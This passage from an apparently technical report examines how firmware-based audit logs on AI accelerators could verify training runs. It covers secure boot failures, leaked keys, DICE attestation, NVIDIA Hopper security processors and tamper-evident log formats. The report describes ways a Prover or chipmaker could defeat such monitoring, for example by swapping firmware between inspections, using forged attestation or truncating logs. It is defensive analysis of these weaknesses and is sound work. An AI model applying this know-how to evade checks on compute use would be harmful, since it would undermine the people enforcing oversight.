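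A check can also fail without tampering. On the DGX B200, updating a GPU's vBIOS directly from a very old release to a recent one can produce a "verification failed" error because the firmware's data format changed in between. NVIDIA also warns that the BMC can occasionally report the wrong firmware version during startup. For both reasons, the Verifier would want a signed statement from the chip itself about what it had loaded.

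### Checks that accept the wrong code

The best-documented failures of signature checking come from servers, PCs and CPUs. None of the following cases involves accelerator firmware, although some concern the BMCs of servers that might contain accelerators.

Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, in BMC firmware from the server manufacturer Supermicro. When an administrator uploaded an update, the BMC read a table in the image itself to determine which parts the signature covered. With either flaw, an attacker could supply a false table, so that the BMC checked genuine signed data and then installed different code. The attacker needed neither the private key nor a weakness in the cryptography. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaws' severity scores as 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10.

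Ivanov tested the second flaw on a motherboard that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust. The BMC installed an altered operating-system kernel and ran it. At start-up, the BMC checked only the bootloader, the small program that loads the kernel, so it didn't detect the change. An accelerator with the same gap might verify its first stage correctly and then run unchecked logging firmware. The board also let Ivanov install older BMC firmware.

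NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, and Supermicro patched it in January 2025. Researchers at Binarly, the firmware-security company where Ivanov works, bypassed that patch and later its replacements. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* attributes one of the later flaws to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-6198. Supermicro released the final patches in January 2026, a year and three release cycles after the first.

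*Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) reports that even then, Supermicro did not replace the signing keys, so the older, vulnerable images still have valid signatures. Other changes prevent a downgrade for now, but the researchers warn that the problem could return. On one of the boards, Supermicro also moved the necessary checks from a protected environment into an ordinary software library, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass them. This is a serious weakness for a Verifier because the Prover administers the BMC.

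### Leaked and misused signing keys

If someone obtains the private key, secure boot will accept whatever they sign. This can be hard to repair, as with Intel's Boot Guard, which protects the start-up firmware of PCs and servers. Code signed by Intel checks a file called the key manifest. The manifest leads to a second file, which the processor uses to check the first block of the computer maker's firmware. A hash burned into the hardware ties this chain to the maker's key.

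*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) traces three leaks. In 2022, private keys appeared on GitHub among 6 gigabytes of files that included Lenovo firmware. In 2023, a ransomware group took 1.5 terabytes of data, also including keys, from the manufacturer MSI. In 2025, Binarly learned that Clevo, a laptop maker, had apparently included Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package. Affected computers remain vulnerable years later because their owners can't change the hash in the hardware. The hash is permanent so that an attacker can't install a new key, but this also means the manufacturer can't retire a leaked one. A chip can avoid this problem if its designer provides, before manufacture, room for several keys and a way to permanently disable one.

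Some manufacturers have relied on keys that were never secret. Matrosov and Pagani examined 80,000 PC and server firmware images spanning more than ten years and found that 10 per cent relied on keys intended only for testing, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". One of the private keys had been public on GitHub for about six months. Several manufacturers used the same test keys in their firmware, so a leak at one company endangered other companies' products. Binarly publicized the problem in 2024, and Matrosov and Pagani found almost no new cases in 2025.

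The two researchers also cite a flaw that Google found in AMD's CPUs. For several generations of chips, AMD checked updates to its microcode, which controls the CPU's basic operations, with the same example key from a published American standard. Google's researchers could therefore make updates that the CPUs accepted as genuine. Accelerator makers could make the same mistake, and outsiders might take years to notice because the checking code is mostly closed.

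### Flaws in properly signed code

Firmware with a valid signature comes from the right company but may still contain mistakes. Matrosov and Pagani describe a flawed program that Microsoft had signed for use during start-up. An attacker could use it to bypass Secure Boot (the version of secure boot built into PCs and servers) on any machine that trusted Microsoft's certificate. Microsoft responded by adding 14 hashes to the list of programs that such machines should refuse.

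A list like this protects only the machines that receive it. When Microsoft blocked an earlier set of programs in July 2024, the official list for other companies' devices did not include them for about six months. A Prover that wanted to keep using a flawed program would not install the update, so a Verifier would need either an accelerator that enforces the list or evidence that the Prover had installed it.

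Flaws can also stay hidden for many years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes one in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, which starts up PCs and servers. The flaw dates from April 2008 and affects computers that load their operating system over a network, a common way to set up servers in bulk. Someone who can reach such a machine while it is starting can crash it. If they also know which firmware build it has, they can run their own code on it without a password. EDK II's maintainers gave the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, a severity score of 9.5 when they disclosed it in October 2026.

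Google's researchers used the flaw to take over a test machine's running firmware and disable the signature checks in memory. The machine then started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. The maintainers had already fixed the source code, but as of 1 December server manufacturers were still releasing the fix model by model.

This flaw is in the host's firmware, so it would not directly let anyone rewrite a log on the accelerator. A Prover already controls the host, so it gains little from the flaw. The flaw would matter more under Shavit's fallback for accelerators without attestation, where the host CPU directs the logging. There, code that takes over the host during start-up could interfere with the log before the operating system loads.

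### Code taken over after start-up

Secure boot checks a firmware image when the chip loads it. If an attacker takes over the running firmware an hour later, the stored image is still intact and properly signed, and secure boot does not run again until the chip restarts.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that hardware on these GPUs prevents anyone from changing the firmware between loading and the next reset, so the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". If the server's firmware had been locked like this, Google could not have switched off the signature checks in the same way. But an attacker doesn't always need to change the code, because firmware also relies on data that has to change while it runs, such as settings, messages from the host and the list of what to do next. If a mistake in the code lets an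 attacker corrupt that data, the attacker can make the original, signed firmware run its instructions in an order its developers never intended. The logging code would still be there, but the chip might skip it or run it on the wrong region of memory.

Restarting the chip removes a takeover that exists only in memory, but training runs can last for months, and the attacker can use the flaw again after the restart unless the flaw is fixed. The Prover also decides when to restart, so it could take over the firmware at the start of a forbidden run and load a clean copy before the inspectors arrive. Attestation based on what the chip loaded at start-up would show the correct firmware throughout.

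The best protection is firmware with few mistakes, and a smaller program is usually easier to get right. Matrosov and Pagani estimate that the BMC firmware they measured contains about 8.9 million lines of code, including libraries and the kernel. They also report that 98 per cent of the UEFI firmware released in 2025 had at least one high-severity vulnerability, although the average number per release is falling. Their company sells tools for finding such flaws, and they did not measure accelerator firmware. Still, the figures suggest that a logging function should run on a small separate processor with as little other code as possible.

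### The chipmaker's own releases

Even if nobody steals the signing key or finds a flaw, the log still depends on what the chipmaker signs. Shavit's plan requires chipmakers to sign only firmware that implements the logging, which makes each chipmaker's release process part of the enforcement.

Shavit cites NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent. In February 2021, when miners were buying up gaming cards, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its Ethereum mining speed. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware were supposed to authenticate one another so that owners couldn't remove the limiter. A month later, NVIDIA released a test driver that still contained internal development code, which lifted the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it.

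The miners used software that NVIDIA had approved, so they did not have to break the signature system, and they had a financial reason to keep that software. A chipmaker could make the same mistake with logging, for instance by releasing a diagnostic version that pauses the log. Anti-rollback would not help at first, because the faulty release would be the newest. The chipmaker would have to publish a corrected version and raise the minimum allowed version above the faulty one, and every Prover who preferred the faulty version would have a reason not to install the correction.

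A chipmaker might also deliberately sign firmware that contains a hidden function. Shavit raises this kind of collusion with the Prover but leaves the problem open. The function could look like an ordinary programming error, and the company could claim it was one if anyone found it. Secure boot would accept the firmware because the signature would be genuine, so other people would have to approve the firmware, examine it or at least know that it exists.

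### Requiring several signatures

The simplest way to restrict the chipmaker is to make the chip require signatures from other parties as well. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes this for the Guarantee Processor, the component that would monitor the accelerator. The processor would accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had authorized it. Different kinds of update could require different approvals, and an update could change the rules for later ones.

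If any k of n parties can approve a firmware release, a malicious release requires k of them to collude or be deceived, while any n − k + 1 can block a release by refusing to sign. With five parties and a threshold of three, it takes three to approve a release or to block one. If all five must sign, secret collusion is much harder, but any one of them can hold up an urgent security fix. This would be dangerous between rival governments, since one side could leave the other's accelerators vulnerable by withholding its signature.

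Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that several large technology companies developed for data-centre chips, already supports signatures from both the vendor and the owner. This protects a cloud company from firmware it has not approved. However, the owner is the Prover, and Shavit fears that the Prover and the vendor might collude, so a Verifier would need its own key to be protected.

Adding that key to existing accelerators would be difficult because their boot ROMs accept only the manufacturer's signature, and nobody can rewrite them. An update could make a later stage of the firmware require a second signature, but the chipmaker could remove that requirement by signing a different version of that stage. To be dependable, the requirement has to be in the boot ROM or the fuses, which probably means waiting for new chips.

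### Reviewing the source code

A second signature adds little protection if the signer doesn't know what it is approving. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, independent security firms review the firmware of data-centre devices so each customer doesn't have to commission its own review. A Verifier could use a similar arrangement or send its own experts, perhaps to a room at the chipmaker's offices where they could read the code but not copy it.

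Chipmakers would have to reveal valuable secrets to firmware reviewers, and every new release would need at least a partial review. Gu and colleagues found that most of the components behind the H100's confidential computing were closed, and that even NVIDIA's published descriptions left many details undefined. The designers of flexible guarantees would avoid the secrecy problem by making their system open source. They note that auditors would find it harder to confirm how firmware behaves on a proprietary chip than on a processor built to be audited.

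Reviewers also miss flaws. The UEFI flaw was in public code for 18 years, and the package containing it had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. A deliberate flaw would be harder to find because its author would try to hide it. Automated review may catch more flaws. Google found the UEFI flaw with a system built on its Gemini models, and The Hacker News reports that an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently from the code alone. Attackers who have the source code can use the same methods, and companies may take months to distribute a fix.

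### Matching the source to the firmware

Reviewers read source code, but the chip runs a compiled version of it. A dishonest chipmaker could show them clean source code and sign firmware compiled from something else. Reproducible builds let reviewers detect this. The chipmaker sets up its build process so that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Reviewers can then compile the code themselves and check that the hash of the result matches the hash of the official release.

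Large open-source projects such as Debian, a version of Linux, have spent years making their software reproducible. Most of this work is removing small differences between builds, such as the date a compiler writes into a file. For a chipmaker, the larger obstacle may be having to give reviewers its build tools as well as its code. NVIDIA also encrypts some of its GPU firmware, so reviewers would need the decrypted file to compare it with their own build.

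A matching hash proves only that the source and the release correspond. If the reviewers overlooked a hidden function in the source code, their build will contain it too, and the hashes will still match. A corrupt compiler could also insert a hidden function into both builds, so the reviewers should ideally use a compiler they obtained or built independently.

### Publishing every release

A chipmaker could pass all of these reviews with its public firmware and still sign a special version for one customer. Requiring it to enter the hash of every signed release in a public log that nobody can edit without detection would make this harder. Google keeps such a log for its Pixel phones' system software. The Verifier could reject any accelerator running firmware whose hash isn't in the log, and rival governments could check that they all see the same log.

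This is probably the least demanding of the four measures, because the chipmaker doesn't have to reveal its source code. On its own, it only makes secret releases visible. A malicious version could appear in the log under an ordinary name and go unnoticed unless someone examined it. The Verifier also has to learn which firmware each accelerator is running without relying on the Prover's word.

Finally, the chipmaker designs the boot ROM as well as the firmware. If it built the ROM to accept a second, secret key, it could give the Prover firmware that never went through approval, review or publication. Examining updates would not reveal the secret key, so the Verifier would also need evidence about the ROM itself.

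## Hardware roots of trust and attestation of the logging firmware

Secure boot limits a chip to signed firmware, but it doesn't show a remote Verifier which signed release the chip loaded. For that, the Verifier needs attestation, a statement about the firmware that the chip signs.

Compromised firmware could sign a false attestation if it had the right key, so the chip must keep that key in its hardware root of trust, where the firmware can't access it. The root of trust is a small, fixed part of the chip that stores secret keys and performs the first security checks before any other code runs.

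### Measuring the firmware

Before the root of trust starts the first piece of firmware, it computes that firmware's hash, which engineers call a measurement. In a measured boot, each stage measures the next before running it. This records what the chip ran but, unlike secure boot, doesn't reject any firmware. An accelerator with an audit log needs both measured boot and secure boot.

Many PCs and servers keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a separate security chip. The TPM holds a running value r. When a stage with hash m is about to start, the TPM replaces r with H(r || m), where || joins two pieces of data. Software can add to r but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious stage can't remove its own measurement.

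The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a simpler standard for components that have no access to a TPM. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) compares the two and explains that under DICE, each stage handles the accumulated measurement and passes it to the next, so the chip doesn't need a separate component to store it. This makes DICE suitable for the small processors inside an accelerator.

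### Deriving a key from the firmware

DICE gives every version of the firmware a different key. In simplified form:

```
device key = KDF(unique device secret, hash of firmware)
```

A key derivation function (KDF) always produces the same key from the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from the key to the unique device secret. This secret is a random number that differs from chip to chip, and only the root of trust can read it.

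The Trusted Computing Group's standard, *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), allows two ways of combining the device secret (UDS) with a hash of the first code that the root of trust measures (FMC): H(UDS || H(FMC)) and HMAC(UDS, H(FMC)). HMAC, a common way to make a message authentication code, protects the secret better than a plain hash. The manufacturer can also include the chip's settings, so the same firmware gets a different key if it starts in a different configuration.

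The root of trust works in this order:

1. The chip resets, which gives the root of trust access to the device secret.
2. The root of trust computes the hash of the first firmware stage.
3. It combines the hash with the secret to derive the key.
4. It blocks access to the secret until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
5. It starts the firmware and hands over the derived key.

The fourth step prevents any firmware from accessing the secret. Each firmware image receives the key that matches its own hash and can't compute the key for any other hash.

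Suppose the approved logging firmware is A and the chip's secret is u. Each time A starts, it receives k_A = KDF(u, H(A)). An attacker gets past the signature check and replaces A with B, which is identical except that it skips every second log entry. The hash changes completely, so B receives an unrelated key, k_B = KDF(u, H(B)). The attacker may well know H(A), since the chipmaker could publish it, but B can't compute k_A without u.

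B therefore can't sign a statement as A. It also can't read data sealed to A, meaning data encrypted with k_A, such as the key that A used to authenticate its log entries. If B controls the storage, it can delete the sealed data, but it can't use that data to forge log entries from A.

Later stages repeat the process. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which describes in detail how to implement the standard, uses each stage's key in place of the device secret to derive the next stage's key. Changing one stage therefore changes the keys of all the stages after it. Each stage must destroy or lock its own key before handing over control.

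The Verifier doesn't have u, so it can't work out which key belongs to A. It relies on certificates, which are signed statements about who or what holds a key. The chip turns each derived value into a private key and a public key, and certifies that the public key belongs to code with a particular hash. The key that signs the first of these certificates comes directly from the device secret, and the manufacturer vouches for it in the factory. B also gets a valid certificate, but it contains B's hash, so B can only prove that it is B running on a genuine chip.

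At least one AI accelerator has used this approach. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a security controller for Graphcore's chips. The controller's first bootloader, stored in one-time-programmable memory, checks and measures a second bootloader in flash. The attestation key depends on the chip, the second bootloader and the firmware that manages protected workloads, so changing either piece of firmware changes the key. Graphcore's purpose was to protect customers' models and data, but the same design could identify logging firmware.

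### Keeping secrets through an update

Under the simple formula, a legitimate firmware update also changes the key, so version 8 cannot open anything that version 7 sealed, including the log's keys.

Google avoids this by deriving two values. The first depends on all the inputs and changes with every update, which makes it suitable for attestation. The second, used for sealing, depends only on stable inputs, chiefly who may sign the firmware and whether the chip is in normal, debug or recovery mode, so it stays the same after an update.

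This is convenient but weaker, because any release signed by the same authority can open the sealed data, including an old version without a log or a malicious one from the chipmaker. Google warns that its sealing only works well with verified boot, another name for secure boot, and includes an appendix on sealing keys that depend on the version. A log would be safest with keys that newer firmware can open but older firmware can't, though even these would not stop a malicious new release.

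Debugging creates another risk. The Trusted Computing Group requires that while a chip's debug port is on, any attempt to read the device secret must fail or return an unrelated value. However, software that runs after the root of trust may turn the port on, and by then the firmware already has its derived key, so the rule does not necessarily protect the key that signs for the log.

### Answering a challenge

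A Verifier that wants to know what a chip loaded would go through these steps:

1. It sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements, using a key that the firmware can't misuse or that matches the firmware's hash.
3. The chip returns the signed report and its certificates.
4. The Verifier checks each certificate in turn, up to a root certificate from the manufacturer, and makes sure that nobody has revoked any of them.
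5. It checks the signature and the nonce. A recording of an earlier report would contain the wrong nonce.
6. It compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of firmware it has approved.

The report can travel through the Prover's own server. The server can block it but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

The nonce also limits when the chip could have signed. If the Verifier sends it at 10:00:00 and gets the answer at 10:00:05, the chip signed during those five seconds. The Internet Engineering Task Force's general model, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, lists two alternatives: synchronized clocks, and epoch identifiers, which are values that a trusted party issues at intervals for devices to include in their reports. A data centre cut off from outside networks couldn't receive nonces remotely and might have to use clocks. The Verifier would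 then have to trust the chip's clock as well. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes accurate timekeeping among its requirements because some of the rules it discusses depend on time.

The response to a challenge identifies the firmware running on the chip now, but the Verifier needs to identify the firmware that wrote each log entry. The firmware could provide this evidence by signing every entry with a key derived from its own hash. If firmware B ran for two weeks in May, its entries would trace to a certificate containing B's hash. B could leave a gap by writing nothing, but it couldn't fill that gap with entries signed as firmware A unless it had A's key. Some log formats replace their keys as the log grows to limit this risk.

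### The security processors in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs already contain many of these mechanisms. Gu and colleagues observed some of them on an H100 but had to infer the rest.

| Component | Apparent role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks and starts the first firmware for the GSP | Launch sequence in NVIDIA's open-source driver, which the researchers intercepted |
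| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the chip and agrees encryption keys with the driver | Driver code and intercepted messages |
| SEC2, a further security processor | Holds the device's identity key and signs attestation reports | NVIDIA patents; an NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the FSP |
| External controller, on some boards | Checks the FSP's firmware before the GPU's own boot ROM does | A post by an NVIDIA engineer on a developer forum |

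The same forum post gives the start-up order as external controller, FSP, GSP, SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe the last handover because it happens inside the chip. They think, based on the driver's code, that SEC2 can also start the GSP in Blackwell, the next generation, which would reverse part of the order.

An NVIDIA GPU's attestation report can be examined directly. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration, and lists the driver and vBIOS versions. The checking software uses those versions to download files of reference values from NVIDIA's online service, then compares the values with the records. It also checks a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, but substitutes its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver is compromised.

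According to the analysis, the GPU derives the attestation key by combining a secret in its fuses with firmware measurements, much as DICE does. The researchers could not observe this derivation because it happens on the chip.

Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 handles attestation, because a user has to trust both. The choice of processor could matter more for an audit log. If NVIDIA put the logging code on the GSP and kept the attestation key on SEC2, an attacker who took over the GSP would not get the key. But Gu and colleagues also connect the device's identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, so outsiders can't be sure how separate the two processors are.

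Hopper's attestation is part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's work from whoever runs the server. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory, so intact, correctly attested logging firmware could hash weights that the host had just altered. Confidential mode adds a firewall. When Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register positions from the host in this mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why those 1,042 remain exposed.

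The firewall was built for a customer who distrusts the server's owner. The customer's protected virtual machine, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, still fully controls the GPU. A Prover that trains its own models on its own servers is both the customer and the owner, so the firewall would not keep it from accessing the weights. The Verifier would also have to attest the software inside the virtual machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are trying to produce credible records of training in roughly this way.

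That would make the log depend on the server's CPU. Confidential mode on the H100 requires a CPU with a protection such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). In *Fabricked* (2026), Schlüter, Wech and Shinde undermined SEV-SNP and forged its attestation reports. A Verifier that checked only the GPU's own signature would not be directly affected, but it would have less information about what the GPU was doing.

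Confidential mode can also slow the work down. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues measured 45 to 70 per cent higher throughput on an H100 with the mode off. Their tests repeatedly swapped language models in and out of the GPU, and encrypting those transfers caused most of the delay. A training run loads data in a different pattern, so the figure is a poor guide to how much confidential mode would slow a Prover's training.

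### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Two open-source projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, let outsiders examine a root of trust in more detail than Hopper allows. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip, while OpenTitan is best known as a separate security chip. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra for roots of trust within the silicon and OpenTitan for Google's separate Titan chips. Caliptra also reuses parts of OpenTitan, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026).

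Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022. *Caliptra* (2025), an overview by CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project, lists data-centre CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives among the target devices. The complete 2.1 version has about 1.64 million logic gates, roughly 62 per cent of which are for cryptography and key storage. Bryankel (2025) adds in *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post, that outside companies review each release and that the project publishes its tests and results. The founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Some of these companies make accelerators and others buy them in large numbers, so a Verifier would want to rely on the published design and the outside reviews rather than on the companies' assurances.

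In its basic form, Caliptra can be made to sign a false report about the logging firmware. CHIPS Alliance's specification for version 2.0 makes the surrounding chip responsible for measuring the code it starts and passing the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. The report would be false if the chip's early start-up code sent the hash of one firmware image while loading another. An optional larger version adds a microcontroller for the chipmaker's own code, and Caliptra loads that code itself. A logging function would be better placed on this microcontroller, since Caliptra wouldn't depend on another processor to measure the logging code.

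OpenTitan has progressed further towards use in named products. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip manufacturer Nuvoton began production in February 2025, and the chip first shipped in Chromebooks in March 2026. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment* reported that Google was also preparing to use it in data centres later that year. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, tested the chip's resistance to physical attacks. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes the work as preparation for deployment in servers, and its later *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* refers to production chips "integrated into servers and Chromebooks", but doesn't name the servers.

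It is harder to say which accelerators contain either design. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" of Caliptra but names no accelerator, and neither does the CHIPS Alliance overview. Google Cloud lists Caliptra among the projects it uses without saying in which chips. The OpenTitan timeline also mentions a root of trust based on a design called Darjeeling, which the chip designer Rivos provisioned in October 2025, but it names no product that contains it. Chipmakers may have included Caliptra without advertising it, but a Verifier could hardly rely on that.

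For a log, the location of the root of trust matters as much as whether its design is open. A separate chip on the server board can check an accelerator's stored firmware before start-up, as the external controller on some H100 boards does. But a separate chip can't monitor what happens inside the accelerator after start-up, and it connects to the accelerator through wires in the Prover's building. A root of trust built into the accelerator avoids those wires, but only the chipmaker can add it, and only to new chips.

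### Firmware taken over after measurement

An attacker who takes over running firmware doesn't change its stored measurement, so later attestation reports still match the reference values.

*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes an attack that exploits this gap. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the interval in which something can change after it is checked. The attack targets the top layer of firmware, which usually contains the device's main application and, on an accelerator, could easily contain the logging code. The researchers say the attack applies to every variant of DICE attestation.

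In one DICE-based design, the chip gives the top firmware layer its own signing key and a certificate that contains the approved hash. An intruder who takes over the layer can use the key. If the intruder also copies it, the key can remain usable after the intrusion ends, because DICE derives the same key each time the same firmware starts. The Trusted Computing Group warns that leaking a secret derived for authorized firmware may let someone impersonate the device.

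In a safer design, an earlier layer or a separate processor would hold the key and sign on request, so the logging code would never have it. An intruder could then request false signatures only while in control of the logging code. If a key has already leaked, installing corrected firmware produces a new one. Google's profile also allows a counter among the inputs, so the owner can change the keys without changing the code. The Verifier still has to learn of the leak and stop accepting the old key.

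### Attestation between inspections

An attestation report made today doesn't show which firmware was running last month, so a Prover could still install the approved firmware just before an inspection, as Shavit warned.

The Verifier can respond by demanding attestation regularly and recording the time of each report. Unpredictable timing helps for the same reason that it helps with weight snapshots. If a Prover runs unapproved firmware a tenth of the time and the Verifier sends one challenge a day at a random moment, the chance of missing the unapproved firmware for thirty days is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. A forbidden training run that kept unapproved firmware loaded for several weeks would fail the first day's challenge.

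This calculation assumes that the Prover has no time to change the firmware before answering. The Verifier would need a deadline shorter than the time it takes to restart the chip and load another version. Honest Provers with a slow network or a power cut will also miss a strict deadline, and a dishonest one can claim the same trouble. The parties would have to agree in advance how many missed answers to tolerate.

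Even with frequent challenges, a chip could restart into unapproved firmware just after one report and return to the approved version before the next. To expose this, the root of trust could count the chip's restarts and include the count in every signed report. If two reports show the same count and the same measurements, the chip kept the same firmware loaded between them. A higher count shows that the chip restarted, but not what it ran in the meantime. The counter would have to survive a loss of power, and the firmware must not be able to reset it.

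The GPU's attestation doesn't cover the BMC, the network cards or the other parts of a server that run separate firmware, so each of these needs its own attestation reports. For its newer rack systems, NVIDIA distinguishes internal roots of trust, which are built into a chip, from external ones. A Verifier would have to decide which neighbouring components could interfere with the log and collect evidence from each one.

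### Trusting the vendor's keys and reference values

On Hopper, NVIDIA signs the firmware, issues the root certificate, runs the service that reports revoked certificates, and publishes the reference values. This arrangement is reasonable for a customer whose main worry is the cloud provider, but it gives much less protection to a Verifier who suspects that the chipmaker is helping the Prover.

A dishonest chipmaker could certify a key that isn't in a chip. The Prover would then keep the key on an ordinary computer, which could sign whatever measurements the Verifier expected. The chipmaker might also have kept a copy of the device secret. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that the manufacturer may know this secret, depending on how it gets onto the chip. Anyone with that copy can use the published formula to compute k_A and sign as A while the chip runs B.

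Better manufacturing can reduce the second danger. In one method in Google's profile, the chip combines at least 256 bits of randomness that it generates or contains internally with at least 256 bits from outside. It releases only the public key, so the factory never needs to handle the finished secret. O'Gara and colleagues similarly advise that a chip should generate its own private key. However, the Verifier has to trust that the chip works this way.

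The Verifier can reduce its dependence on the vendor's certificates by recording each chip's public key during a visit and issuing its own certificate. Data-centre operators want something similar, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a talk by Google and AMD engineers on letting operators and their tenants add identity certificates independent of the vendor's. A Verifier's certificate would stop the chipmaker from secretly adding nonexistent chips later, but it couldn't prove that a key recorded during the visit existed only inside the chip.

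Reference values are easier to obtain without relying on the vendor. The IETF model separates the role of supplying them from the role of vouching for the device. A Verifier with the source code and a reproducible build could compute the hashes itself. If it accepts the chipmaker's list instead, a release with a hidden way to disable logging will still pass attestation.

These measurements don't cover the root of trust itself. DICE measures the code that runs after it, and the Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to update DICE through a secure process of their own. Such an update should normally leave the derived key unchanged, so the Verifier wouldn't detect it from a report. It also wouldn't detect a secret second signing key in the boot ROM. If the design is open, experts can check it for such a key, but they would have to examine the silicon to find out whether the factory followed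 the design.

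## Log formats that expose later changes

Suppose attestation reports show that a chip ran approved logging firmware until June and different firmware afterwards. The Verifier can discount every entry since June, but the later firmware could also have rewritten the earlier entries. The log's format can't prevent this. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey explain that only write-once hardware can stop an intruder from deleting entries. Cryptography can reveal the deletion if someone later checks the log.

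### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry comes with a hash that depends on all the entries so far. If m(i) is the content of entry i and c(0) is a fixed starting value, then:

```
c(i) = H(c(i−1) || m(i))
```

Changing entry m(2) changes the hash c(2), which changes c(3) and every later value. A Verifier who recorded only the 32-byte hash c(5) at the last inspection can detect any change to the first five entries by recomputing the chain from them.

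Without that note, the chain gives no protection against compromised firmware. Computing a hash requires no secret, so firmware that alters entry 2 can recompute c(2) to c(5) and produce an equally valid chain. Signing c(5) with an ordinary key doesn't help if the compromised firmware can use the same key to sign the replacement. While it is still intact, the firmware needs to use a secret that is erased before an attacker takes control.

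### A new key for every entry

The usual solution is to replace the key after each entry. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit the cryptographers Bellare and Yee with first defining the property that this gives a log, and Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar scheme. In simplified form, both work like this:

```
tag:       t(i)   = MAC(k(i), i, m(i), t(i−1))
next key:  k(i+1) = H(k(i))
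```

The firmware computes a tag for entry i with the current key k(i) and stores the tag with the entry. It then hashes the key to get the next one and overwrites the old key. Since reversing the hash is infeasible, an intruder who finds k(4) can compute k(5) and k(6) but not k(3), and so can't forge tags for the first three entries. This property is called forward integrity. The auditor has k(1), so it can compute every key and check every tag.

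Whoever has k(1) can rewrite the log from the beginning, so it matters who creates that key. A Verifier could load it into the chip during an inspection. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine can generate the first key itself and send it, encrypted, to a trusted machine, which replies with a signed confirmation. The logging machine records the confirmation, or closes the log with an error entry if none arrives in time. Without this step, an intruder could delete the entire log and claim that the confirmation never came and the log never started.

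### Five entries and one intruder

Suppose a chip is due to make five entries in fifty days, and an intruder takes over its firmware just after the third entry. The firmware has already replaced k(3) with k(4). The intruder now has k(4) and complete control of the log's storage.

| What the intruder does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes entry 2 | t(2) no longer matches, and making a new one would take k(2) |
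| Deletes entry 2 but keeps entry 3 | The numbers skip from 1 to 3 |
| Writes false entries 4 and 5 | Nothing wrong, because k(4) leads to k(5) |
| Deletes entry 3 and writes nothing more | A valid log with two entries |

No log format can prevent the third attack. The fourth can succeed because nothing in entries 1 and 2 depends on entry 3.

Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who takes control after the firmware has written an entry but before it has replaced the key can still alter that entry. Firmware should therefore complete both steps without a pause.

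The auditor has to check every tag, not just the newest. If the intruder changes the content of entry 2 but leaves t(2) alone, t(2) is the only tag that fails. The tag on entry 3 still passes because it depends on t(2), which hasn't changed, and the intruder can add a valid tag for entry 4. Ma and Tsudik found a version of this weakness in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, where an assistant can examine a log by recomputing its hash chain and asking the trusted machine to check only the final tag. The trusted machine would detect the change later if it received the full log and checked all the tags. An auditor has little reason to take this shortcut when an accelerator makes 36 or 37 entries a year, as in Shavit's examples.

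### Deleting the newest entries

The attack in the last row of the table is called truncation. Ma and Tsudik point out that an auditor normally can't know how many entries to expect without either regular contact with the machine or a fixed logging rate. Most systems log events as they happen, so they have no fixed rate.

Shavit's scheme doesn't add log entries at a fixed rate either, because the Prover could prepare for a predictable snapshot. However, the firmware could take snapshots at random times and still add an entry every hour. Most entries would record only that no snapshot was due. At 64 bytes each, a year of hourly entries would take up about 560 kilobytes, and an auditor would expect 8,760 of them. The Prover could still explain missing entries by saying that the chip was switched off.

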